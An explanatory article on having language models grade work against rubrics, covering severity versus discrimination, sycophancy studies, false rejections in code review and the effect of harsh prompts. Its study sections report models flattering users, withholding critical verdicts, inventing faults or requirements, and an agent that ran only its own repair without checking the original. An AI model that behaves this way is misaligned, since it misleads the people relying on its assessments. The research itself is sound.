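# Grading against a rubric to make language-model feedback calibrated

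## When is a language model's criticism justified?

Rubric-anchored grading means having a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mark a piece of work against a written standard. Teachers, researchers and AI developers give these models essays, exam answers, scientific papers and the output of other models, and ask for a score, a list of faults or both. The feedback is inexpensive and fluent, but it can vary with things unrelated to the work, including the tone of the request. Feedback is calibrated when its criticisms are as frequent and as serious as the faults in the work. People who use a written standard hope it will make the feedback better calibrated.

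In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, to comment on a short business argument. The argument cites market research that places customers' preferences on a spectrum, and proposes serving existing and new customers together instead of choosing between them. In ten tries, the model never asserted a flaw in the reasoning. It praised the argument for rejecting a false dichotomy and judged it reasonable overall, if more suggestive than conclusive. The researchers then sent the same request with a note in the model's memory from an earlier conversation in which a student had asked for strict marking. The model now called the rejection of the dichotomy a straw man, and it asserted a flaw with each of ten such notes. Across 40 sound arguments, notes of this kind raised the share that Opus 4.7 wrongly faulted from about 1% to 60%.

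Kindness can also distort a model's criticism. After reading a note from a student who had failed an exam and wanted comfort, the model usually approved a probability solution that ended in 12/221, although the arithmetic gives 11/221. It missed the error with nine of ten notes, compared with two of ten tries without a note.

The tone of the feedback can also come from the request. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rate conference papers on a scale that runs to 10. The model gave most papers an 8, but when told to be a tough reviewer, it gave about 73% of them a 6. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), one model marked the same exam answers far too low under a strict prompt, far too high under a lenient one and nearly right under a neutral one. Such feedback can be called "mood-driven" if "mood" means the tone of the request.

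### Graders, rubrics and answer keys

A grader is a language model that scores or comments on a piece of work; much of the literature calls it a "judge". The information given to graders varies considerably. Opus 4.7 had only the business argument and a request for comment. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) gave each grader a question, the official answer (called the reference answer, or answer key) and a student's reasoning, and asked for a verdict of correct or incorrect. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) added guidelines for sorting pupils' science answers into two, three or five categories.

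Such guidelines are a simple rubric. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that can be checked one by one and are clear enough for a second evaluator to repeat the check. A holistic rubric yields a single overall judgement. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as evidence and organisation. An atomic rubric breaks the standard into yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the essay give the date of the treaty?"

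The idea comes from educational measurement, which distinguishes two ways of interpreting a mark. Norm-referenced assessment ranks candidates against each other, as marking on a curve does, while criterion-referenced assessment compares each candidate with a standard. A driving test is criterion-referenced because the examiner passes everyone who can drive, whether that is two candidates in ten or all ten. The criterion is the body of skill that the test covers, though people often take it to be the pass mark. The difference matters here because raising the pass mark makes a test harder without making it clearer what good driving is.

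In *Beyond Rating*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried a strict prompt on AI reviewers of research papers, with instructions to suppress the tendency to encourage and not to fear low scores. Neither instruction helps a reviewer tell which papers deserve low scores. The prompt needs criteria for that. In rubric-anchored grading, each point given or withheld must follow from a stated criterion or a reference answer.

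### Severity and discrimination

Severity, the opposite of leniency, is how low a grader scores overall, regardless of the work. Discrimination is how well the grader separates better work from worse. A grader can become much more severe without discriminating any better.

Suppose a grader receives 100 exam answers, 50 sound and 50 faulty. Under a neutral request, it accepts 42 of the sound answers and 8 of the faulty ones. When told to be harsh, it accepts 25 of the sound answers and 1 of the faulty ones, so it catches 7 more faulty answers but rejects 17 more sound ones. It now rejects 74 answers, although only 50 are faulty. About a third of those (25 of 74) are false rejections, meaning rejections of sound work, compared with 8 of 50 under the neutral request. A teacher who counted only the faulty answers caught, 49 out of 50, would conclude that the harsh instruction had greatly improved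 the grading.

Signal-detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how observers pick out a signal from noise, puts numbers on the difference. Let H be the share of sound work that the grader accepts, and F the share of faulty work that it accepts. F is thus the rate of false acceptance, a positive verdict on faulty work. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z takes a share and gives the point on a bell curve below which that share of the curve lies, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

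In the model behind the formulas, each answer gives the grader some amount of evidence that it is sound. The amounts for sound answers form a bell curve, and those for faulty answers form an overlapping curve of the same width, centered somewhat lower. The grader accepts every answer with evidence above a threshold. The distance between the two peaks is d', the measure of discrimination. The position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks is c, and a positive c means a severe grader.

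| Invented grader | Sound answers accepted | Faulty answers accepted | Negative verdicts | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 42 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 50 | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Harsh request, same discrimination | 25 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 74 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Harsh request, worse discrimination | 25 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 70 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Better discrimination | 48 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 50 | 3.50 | 0.00 |

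In the example, the harsh request moves only the threshold and leaves d' unchanged, apart from rounding. Harshness can also lower d' if the grader starts to reject answers for reasons unrelated to their faults. It may then catch only 3 more faulty answers for the same 17 extra false rejections. A useful rubric should produce the result in the bottom row, with fewer errors of both kinds and no increase in complaints.

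In real models, discrimination and threshold can vary separately. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, used the formulas to study a different decision, whether a model should call a software tool. Two models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost the same accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, whether or not it was needed. The researchers also retrained four models, which shifted their thresholds with no significant change in discrimination.

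A grader's c depends on the mix of examples in the test, so it isn't directly comparable with a c from another test. It also reflects any bias towards a particular word. When Dong and colleagues reversed their question so that "No" meant "act", they found that four of the sixteen models they tested had seemed reluctant to act mostly because they were biased towards answering "No". A grader that keeps printing "incorrect" could be similarly biased towards that word.

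In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how severely 12 language models graded 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the most severe 189 below. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model, Amazon's nova-lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Sunkavalli then estimated its average offset from 100 human-scored essays and corrected its scores by that amount. False rejections fell to 10% of essays, while false acceptances rose from 1% to 16%. The correction was well worth making because the pass mark had been so badly placed for this model's scores. But about a quarter of the essays were still wrongly passed or failed, since shifting every score by the same amount cannot make a grader better at telling stronger essays from weaker ones.

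Weak discrimination between good and bad work is harder to spot, since the feedback on any single work may look reasonable. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for automated reviewers of scientific papers, human reviewers identified more critical flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones. That result is partly circular, because their reviews had informed the decisions. Still, of the five automated systems, only one showed a significant difference between accepted and rejected papers, and only on one measure.

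### What the usual measures hide

Few grading studies report d' and c. Most compare the grader's scores with human scores, but human graders disagree with each other, which limits how closely any grader can match them.

The mean signed error, the average of the grader's score minus the human score, measures severity directly, but errors in opposite directions cancel. In *Beyond Grading Accuracy* (2026), the model Gemma3-27b had a mean signed error of only −0.007 against teaching assistants because its marks were too high about as often as too low. On one criterion, it awarded undeserved points so often that its accuracy was 46.7%. The direction of the errors can also depend on the quality of the essay. Sunkavalli's graders averaged 62 points above the human score on the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays and 216 below it on the strongest fifth, though chance errors in the human scores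 exaggerate that contrast. A check against a second human rater confirmed the pattern on two of four sets of English essays, found no pattern on the third and found the reverse on the fourth.

Mean absolute error is the average distance between the two scores, ignoring direction, so overestimates and underestimates don't cancel. One run in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* had a mean signed error of +0.01 and a mean absolute error of 4.29. But a grader can get a low mean absolute error by staying near the most common score. In Li and colleagues' test set, 70% of the human ratings were a 5 or a 6. From the distribution they report, a reviewer who gave every paper a 6 without reading it would have a mean absolute error of about 0.97 against the individual human ratings. Only two of the fifteen AI systems in their comparison had a lower error.

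Rank correlation measures how closely two graders order the same works, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A constant offset, such as one grader scoring every essay 200 points lower, changes neither rank correlation nor ordinary correlation. All 12 of Sunkavalli's graders had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, even though the most lenient and the most severe were 219 points apart. Graders can also have an offset when they use a rubric. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), a study of handwritten university exams, the grader worked from three rubric files and its correlation with the human marker was among the highest in recent work, but it gave 0.68 marks too many on average, which matters most to students near a grade boundary.

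The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the works, as opposed to differences between graders and chance. Papers do not always make clear which of its two versions they use. The absolute-agreement version counts differences in graders' severity as disagreement, and the consistency version leaves them out. In Sunkavalli's data, differences among the essays and their set topics account for 60% of the variation, and differences in severity account for 17%. The same scores therefore give an intraclass correlation of about 0.60 for absolute agreement and 0.72 for consistency.

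Neither version shows that the graders are right, because graders can share an error, and a single grader can repeat its own across runs. Averaging repeated runs makes a score more stable but doesn't remove such repeated errors. Nine of the 12 graders gave dependable scores from a single run, yet on three of the four English essay sets, even the best grader's error was larger than the difference between two trained people's scores.

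### Scores, confidence and individual criticisms

Both scores and statements of confidence can be called calibrated, but neither kind of calibration guarantees that a particular criticism is fair. Scores are calibrated if they agree with those competent people would give, across the whole range of quality. Statements of confidence are calibrated if they match how often the grader is right, so that, for example, four in five of the verdicts it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In the 100-answer example, a grader that put the chance of soundness at 50% for every answer would be perfectly calibrated in this second sense, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone distinguish sound answers from unsound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) similarly criticizes the usual calibration error for mixing up discrimination with a general tendency towards cautious or confident answers.

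Confidence is still useful when it varies with the difficulty of the case. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each answer, used agreement between the runs as the measure of confidence, and left the disputed answers to people. When the grader used two categories, requiring more agreement raised accuracy on the answers it graded from 77.4% to 81.1%, but reduced the share it graded from 98.2% to 85.6%.

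To be justified, a criticism must name a fault that is really in the work and that counts against it under the standard in use. Li and colleagues argue that a correct rating is of little value to authors if the review invents errors. In their comparison, the small model Qwen3-8B came closer to the human ratings than GPT-5.2, with a mean absolute error of 1.03 against 1.14. But its reviews covered only 25% of the weaknesses that the best-matching human reviewer had raised, against 42% for GPT-5.2. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar gap in feedback on student work in a software engineering course. The model feedback could be accurate about what students had left out, but not about what they had misunderstood, and its tone stayed positive whatever the quality of the answer.

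The claim for rubric-anchored grading is that tying every lost point to a criterion or a reference answer makes negative verdicts depend on the work rather than the tone of the request. To test this, researchers need to grade the same works with and without the rubric, under friendly, neutral and harsh requests, and count both false acceptances and false rejections. The claim fails if a harsh request still lowers the grades of sound work when the rubric is in place. It is weakened if the rubric only shifts the threshold, or if the grader cites a criterion and then describes a fault that isn't there. If a plain neutral request works equally well without the rubric, the rubric is unnecessary.

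Some evidence already contradicts the simplest form of the claim. Liang and colleagues also tested five Claude models on proofs from mathematical olympiads, with and without notes from users asking for rigour. All five models gave strong proofs lower grades when the notes were included, even when the models also had a reference solution and a rubric.

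## What goes wrong when a model is asked for its opinion or told to look for faults?

Liang and colleagues' notes are a recent variation on an older experiment. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on maths solutions, arguments and poems. They then repeated each request with a remark in which the user claimed to like the text, to dislike it, to have written it or not to have written it. GPT-4 judged whether each new comment was more positive than the first. The assistants tended to be more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.

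This is sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want to hear. It can make feedback too harsh as well as too positive, because a model can also agree with a user who dislikes a text. The experiment could not show which comments were right, because it compared them with other comments rather than with the faults in the text.

Training is part of the cause, because developers train assistants to give answers that people rate highly, and this tends to reward flattery. Sharma and colleagues found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Cheng (2025) found that people rated sycophantic replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

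### Verdicts that models withhold

A model may give a critical verdict on a text but omit it when replying to the person concerned. In *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They first asked seven models to comment on the actions of "the narrator", using five neutral wordings and taking the majority verdict. Then they sent each model the same posts as ordinary user messages.

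In one post, a juror recognizes the defendant as someone who behaved badly at college, keeps quiet about it and pushes the jury towards a conviction. When a model was asked about the juror, it called this highly unethical and potentially illegal. Its reply to the juror was much milder, noting that jurors are expected to be impartial and that disclosing the connection might have been beneficial.

Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld the smallest share of its critical verdicts when it answered the user (27.7%), and Llama 3.3 withheld the largest (46.3%). Changes in the other direction were rare, at 4.0% for Llama and none for Claude. Information about the user's emotional state widened the gap for most models, and loneliness and distress had the largest effects.

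The withheld verdicts weren't necessarily correct. Claude found 94% of the narrators at fault and the small model Qwen 2.5 only 58%, so the models differed greatly in severity even with nobody to please. The user also hadn't asked for an evaluation, which may partly explain why the models withheld their verdicts. And the posts are about people's conduct, so the percentages may not carry over to essays or code.

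The form of the user's message matters too. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 yes-or-no questions on debatable topics, such as whether al dente pasta is better than soft pasta. They turned each into ten statements that varied in certainty, in whether they affirmed or denied the claim, and in whether the opinion belonged to "I" or "the user". Two grader models scored the replies of GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for flattery, excessive agreement and three related habits.

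Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy, and replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. The score also rose with the user's certainty. The researchers then had a model turn each statement into a question before answering it. On their statistical scale, where lower means less sycophantic, replies to the original statements scored 1.13. Telling the model not to be sycophantic lowered the score to 0.51, and rewording the statements as questions lowered it to 0.16. The score fell to −0.55 when a separate model did the rewording, so that the answering model never saw the statement.

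Someone who wants feedback can apply this by asking "Is the argument in this essay sound?" instead of writing "I think the argument in this essay is sound". But the experiment's topics had no clear right answers, so it doesn't show that the less agreeable replies were more accurate.

### The cost of instructions against flattery

Telling a model not to flatter is simpler, but it works unevenly. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that such an instruction reduced sycophancy moderately in six models and sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell close to zero when the models were instead taught to consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to real evidence.

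An instruction can also reduce flattery while making replies worse in another way. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in 500 scenarios where a simulated user sends five messages and presses for a particular response. The user might be a team lead, frustrated by a colleague's missed deadline, who wants help with a complaint saying the delay was deliberate. A good reply acknowledges the frustration and also explains that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent. The researchers scored these two parts separately and called the acknowledgement "calibrated validation".

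With an ordinary system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation), the models failed 26.2% to 64.4% of the scenarios that tested for sycophancy, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate. A prompt that put accuracy first cut Gemini's rate to 7.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 27.4% to 3.1%. But Gemini's validation failure rate rose from 5.5% to 41.8%, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 1.8% to 12.8%. Validation failures rose in all eight models, although only five of the increases were statistically significant.

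In this experiment, validation means recognizing a person's feelings and choices, not praising good work, so the results don't show whether an accuracy prompt makes a grader overlook an essay's strengths. The loss of warmth was largely avoidable. A third prompt, which asked for proportionate warmth as well as accuracy, cut Gemini's sycophancy failures to 24.9% without increasing validation failures. But Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned that prompt against their own scoring rules, so it may do less well elsewhere.

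A grader that resists pressure also needs to accept a good objection, for example when an author points out that a supposed error isn't one. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured both abilities in four small open models. When a model answered correctly, they pushed back without giving a reason and recorded whether it switched to a wrong answer. When it answered wrongly, they gave it a reference note and recorded whether it corrected itself.

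They then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, the training reduced Llama-3.1-8B's unjustified switches by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced justified corrections by about 50 points. Training for both goals at once helped, but the goals still conflicted in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. They found that the two behaviours depend on many of the same model components, which may explain why training had trouble separating them. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes similar side effects of earlier methods, which often left models rejecting users' correct claims and defending their own wrong answers.

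Prompts may not do the same damage. One of the *FIGS* rules requires a model to change its position when the user supplies good new evidence, and none of the eight models broke this rule under either the ordinary prompt or the accuracy prompt. Those models are also much stronger than the ones Ma and colleagues trained.

### When a model must explain and repair

A request to look for faults can lead a model to reject work that has none. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) studied this with short computer programs, which are easier to check than essays. The more than 700 tasks came from three public collections: HumanEval and MBPP, which contain short Python exercises, and QuixBugs, which contains algorithms with known bugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a buggy one. The reviewers were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two open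 models, and none could run the code.

The researchers used three prompts, each of which gave the model the requirement and the program and asked whether the program met the requirement. The simplest asked only for a yes or no. The next also asked for a short explanation. The fullest asked the model, if it answered no, to explain the problem by citing particular lines or behaviours and then to fix the code. The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected under the simplest and fullest prompts.

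| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | QuixBugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 73.2% | 35.9% → 87.9% | 35.0% → 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 36.0% | 58.5% → 62.3% | 40.0% → 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 34.1% | 34.7% → 39.6% | 25.0% → 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 84.1% | 74.7% → 88.2% | 52.5% → 77.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 48.8% | 60.9% → 74.3% | 40.0% → 62.5% |

False rejections rose in every case. On HumanEval, the fullest prompt raised the number of correct programs GPT-4o rejected from 43 of 164 (26.2%) to 120 (73.2%), and reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 4 to 0. Much of the increase in false rejections came from asking for an explanation, which alone raised the rate to 58.5%. This request had less consistent effects in other models. Mistral rejected fewer correct HumanEval programs when asked to explain, but accepted more than twice as many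 buggy ones.

The prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation and repair. A model that followed this order gave its verdict before writing the explanation, so just being asked to explain seems to have changed the verdict. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a longer prompt may suggest a different standard to the model, for instance that good practice counts as well as correctness. They used only one wording of each prompt, so they couldn't separate the effects of task and phrasing.

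They also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Almost half (48.2%) were based on alleged logic errors in the program, often without an example that would show the error. Another 14.1% were based on requirements the model had invented, 13.2% on alleged boundary mistakes, such as "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", and 11.7% on a misreading of the requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

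The invented requirements matter for rubric-anchored grading because the models added them even though every program came with a written standard. Jin and Chen suggest requiring a reviewer to cite the exact clause that the program violates and give an input on which it fails, but they didn't test this.

Sometimes the explanation didn't support the verdict. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation matched the "yes" or "no" that came with it. It found 61 contradictions in its own reviews, and in 93% of them the verdict was "no" but the explanation gave reasons why the program was correct. Gemini's reviews contained 147 contradictions, mostly a "yes" followed by a description of a defect.

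### Threshold and discrimination in the code reviews

The formulas for d' and c show whether the fullest prompt made the models better at telling correct programs from buggy ones or only more severe. On HumanEval, Claude's false rejections rose from 26.2% to 36.0%, so H, the share of correct programs it accepted, fell from 0.738 to 0.640. F, the share of buggy programs it accepted, fell from 0.0244 to 0.0061. For the simplest prompt:

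d' = z(0.738) − z(0.0244) = 0.64 + 1.97 = 2.61

c = −(0.64 − 1.97) / 2 = 0.67

For the fullest prompt:

d' = z(0.640) − z(0.0061) = 0.36 + 2.51 = 2.87

c = −(0.36 − 2.51) / 2 = 1.07

Claude became more severe, and its discrimination seems to have improved slightly. But F fell because Claude accepted one buggy program instead of four, and d' is very sensitive to small counts. If Claude had accepted two, d' would have stayed at 2.61 and c would still have risen to 0.95, so the shift in the threshold is much clearer than any gain in discrimination.

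Under the simplest prompt, GPT-4o had the same two error rates as Claude, so its d' and c were also the same. Under the fullest prompt it accepted no buggy programs, and the formulas don't work with a rate of zero. A common fix is to count the zero as half a program, which gives a d' of about 2.1 and a c of about 1.7. The fall in d' depends on that substitution, but the model had clearly become much stricter.

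Jin and Chen never told a model to be harsh, so their experiment shows only the effect of asking for explanations and repairs. It also doesn't show whether the written requirement helped, because they never removed it.

### Checking a rejection by running the code

Jin and Chen also tried to catch false rejections automatically. When a model rejected a program and proposed a repair, their filter ran both versions on the collection's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o. If both versions passed and behaved identically, the repair had been unnecessary, and the filter changed the verdict to "yes". It also did so if only the original passed. The rejection stood if only the repair passed. If both failed, the filter fell back on the collection's own tests and allowed up to two more rounds of review.

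Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptances rose slightly in most cases. Some of the starting rates differ from those in the main experiment (Claude's on HumanEval was 46.0%, not 36.0%), so the size of the improvement is approximate. The tests serve as a kind of answer key, which someone asking for comments on an essay doesn't have.

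### The same experiment with 2026 models

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, and checked the original materials. The test files for MBPP defined their checks but never ran them, so every MBPP program that loaded counted as passing. The 533 MBPP pairs also covered only 91 different requirements, so one faulty program labelled correct could count against a reviewer several times.

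Farrag therefore ran the programs against the strongest public tests and removed those with doubtful labels. A later search still found defects in 79 of the programs that had passed as correct. One was supposed to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For 7 it returned 6, although 6 factorial is 720, which isn't divisible by 7. Under the original scoring, a reviewer who correctly rejected that program would have been marked as making a false rejection.

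| Models and labels | False rejection, verdict only | False rejection, explain and fix | False acceptance, verdict only | False acceptance, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Six 2026 models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Six 2026 models, audited labels, Java programs added | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
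| Six 2026 models, labels corrected after the later search | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

The effect is real in current models, but much smaller. With the original labels, the newer models rejected about a third as many correct programs as the older ones, but the fuller prompt increased rejections by a similar factor (1.37, compared with 1.45 in the original study). The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs the models had rejected.

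In the audited data, the models rejected more correct programs under the fuller prompt and caught almost no additional bugs. Using pooled rates, c rose from 0.54 to 0.71 and d' fell from 3.57 to 3.40. The fall in d' is uncertain because the change in false acceptance was small enough to be due to chance. The models also varied widely. When asked only for a verdict, GPT-6 Luna rejected 24.8% of the correct programs and GLM 5.3 Flash rejected 1.9%. Under the fuller prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% and the smaller Haiku rejected 18.6%.

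A rejection is more useful when it comes with a good explanation. When the six models correctly rejected a buggy program, other models judged that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect, and 93.1% of the proposed repairs passed the tests. Farrag estimates that if 10 of 100 programs are buggy, asking for explanations and repairs adds about 2 false rejections and yields about 9 working repairs. That tradeoff is worthwhile for a programmer who will read the explanations. But about a third of the rejections would still be of correct programs, so an automatic system that uses only the verdict would do better with the simpler prompt.

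The filter also helped less than in the original study, reversing 62 of the 195 rejections of supposedly correct Python programs. Many of the remaining rejections had merit. In 82 of them, the program and the proposed repair gave different outputs on some input. Farrag compared those outputs with the written requirement and found that the requirement supported the repair in 57 cases and the original program in 2.

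Evidence from running code helps only if it bears on the alleged fault. When Farrag gave the models the results of running the examples in each requirement, false rejections fell by only 1.5 percentage points, and with the corrected labels there was no clear change. In a separate trial, a coding agent based on GPT-6.2 Astra could run the programs itself. It accepted no buggy HumanEval programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones. It issued commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it replaced the program with its own repair and ran only the repair, so it never checked whether the original was broken.

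Unneeded repairs can do harm. Among the repairs proposed for programs that still counted as correct after the later search, 28.9% failed the tests or didn't run. Huang and colleagues, whom Farrag cites, had already found in 2023 that models correcting themselves without outside feedback can spoil a correct answer. McAleese and colleagues, who developed critic models at OpenAI, reported in 2024 that longer critiques can contain more invented defects or dwell on trivial ones. In a 2026 study that Farrag also cites, Mao and colleagues told AI agents that correct work was faulty, and the agents damaged it while trying to fix it.

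### Other kinds of review

Models over-reject hardware designs as well as Python and Java code. *RTLReview-Bench* (2026), which Farrag describes as the closest study of current models, tested twelve models. They rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct designs, and all but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy ones.

Models that review code can also become too lenient. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on "code smells", which are signs of poor design in a program. Changing only the prompt's wording reversed 40% to 72% of their verdicts. When told that the code had already passed an automated check, the models tended to accept the claim, and for some smells they found no cases at all.

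Even with written criteria, missed faults are sometimes the larger problem. Shefa, Salado and colleagues (2026), in *Two Truths and A Lie?*, had ten OpenAI and Anthropic models assess engineering requirements, the statements of what a system must do, against criteria from a professional body for systems engineers. The best Anthropic model found a median of 47% of the problems experts had identified and wrongly flagged 11% of the items that had none. The models almost always missed unnecessary or incorrect requirements, which take engineering judgement to recognize. Newer models were not consistently better than older ones.

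## Does a rubric protect grading from an order to be harsh?

A teacher who finds a model's marks too generous may tell it to be strict. This can distort the marks even when the model has a rubric stating what earns each point. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* tested this on two university exams. On the first, a three-sentence order to be harsh made most of the open-weight models (those anyone can download) useless as graders, although they had a detailed rubric and a reference answer. The leading commercial models also marked students down, but much less.

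The first exam was a practical test in computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images, and was worth 35 points without bonuses. The 570 students wrote code for tasks such as classifying pictures, and two people marked each student's work independently. The models received the student's code along with the question, the rubric, a reference answer, grading guidelines and the points for each step. They returned a score with a written explanation. They couldn't run the code, and the researchers had removed its saved output, so the models had no results showing whether it worked.

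### Human disagreement as a yardstick

The researchers compared each model's total with the average of the two human totals. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a mean absolute error of 1.64 points, while the two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. This comparison favours the model because some of the graders' individual errors cancel in their average, which makes the average an easier target than one person's marks.

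A rough calculation shows the size of the advantage. Suppose that each person's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. The typical gaps are then:

one person and another: √(s² + s²) = 1.41s

a third person and the average of two: √(s² + s²/2) = 1.22s

A third person, as accurate as the first two, would therefore have an error of about 2.26 on this exam (2.61 × 1.22/1.41). Even a perfect grader would have an error of about 1.31, because the human average is slightly wrong. Gemini's error of 1.64 is still very good, but it is fairer to compare it with 2.26.

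The researchers also used a fairer test. For each student, they averaged the model's distances from the two human scores and subtracted the distance between those scores:

d = (|model − G₁| + |model − G₂|) / 2 − |G₁ − G₂|

A negative average d means the model disagrees with the people less than they disagree with each other. Gemini 3 Flash passed, with an average d of −0.54. GPT-5.5's average was +0.19, too close to zero to distinguish it from a human grader, even though its error of 2.43 against the human average also looks better than 2.61. Claude Opus 5 was clearly worse than a human grader, with an average of +1.13.

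The standard of comparison depends on who did the marking. Ten fixed pairs of graders marked the exam, and the average disagreement within a pair ranged from 0.85 to 3.55 points. In six pairs, one grader was consistently harsher than the other. The two totals for one student's work were 24.1 points apart.

### What the order did

The ordinary prompt described the model as a "strict but fair teaching assistant". The harsh version replaced this with three sentences. The first was "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." The second was an instruction to "Award the MINIMUM defensible score" for any task that was incomplete, buggy or different from what the rubric required. The third was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

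The researchers treated a grader as unusable if its mean absolute error reached 8 points, about three times the disagreement between human graders. All 17 open-weight models stayed below that limit under the ordinary prompt, but 14 exceeded it under the harsh one. The human graders gave an average of about 26 points. Under the harsh prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave every student zero, Mistral-Small-24B gave almost every student zero, and GLM-4-9B gave an average of 0.56.

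Larger models weren't reliably safer. GLM-4.5-Air, with 106 billion parameters, had an error of 21.02, while a Qwen model with 7 billion stayed just inside the limit at 7.92. The two largest, both Qwen models, also remained usable. Most of the open models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Among the commercial models, the order raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's error from 1.86 to 2.75, GPT-5.5's from 2.43 to 4.43 and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. None came near the limit, but the limit is lax. GPT-5.5 was about as reliable as a human grader under the ordinary prompt, but under the order it gave students 4.25 points too few on average. The order also raised the error of Gemini 3 Flash, the best grader under the ordinary prompt, from 1.23 to 4.23 in a test on about 100 students. That is more than the 3.43 points by which the human graders differed on the same students.

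The order to be harsh lowered Gemini Flash-Lite's average total by about 3.7 points but barely changed its rank correlation with the human scores, which went from 0.84 to 0.83. Gemini Flash-Lite is the only commercial model with published rank correlations under both prompts.

### Tone and scoring policy

The researchers tested each sentence of the order separately on three open models to find out which part made the grading less accurate. The table shows the mean absolute error on the 35-point exam.

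| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Mistral-Small-24B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.49 | 3.66 | 7.31 |
| "HARSH teaching assistant" only | 9.37 | 5.62 | 8.46 |
| Harsh, plus minimum scores | 15.55 | 10.33 | 23.45 |
| Harsh, plus no partial credit | 12.92 | 26.04 | 26.04 |
| All three sentences | 20.26 | 26.03 | 26.04 |

Calling the model harsh added less than two points of error. Either of the other two sentences made all three models unusable, and the ban on partial credit alone made Mistral and Llama stop grading.

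The reverse test led to the same conclusion. When the researchers kept both scoring instructions but called the model "FAIR", Mistral's error was still 25.05. When they replaced "strict" with "harsh" in the ordinary prompt and gave no scoring instructions, the errors of five models rose by less than one point. Two other prompts asked for rigorous or exacting use of the rubric, without the scoring instructions, and each made only 2 of 13 models unusable.

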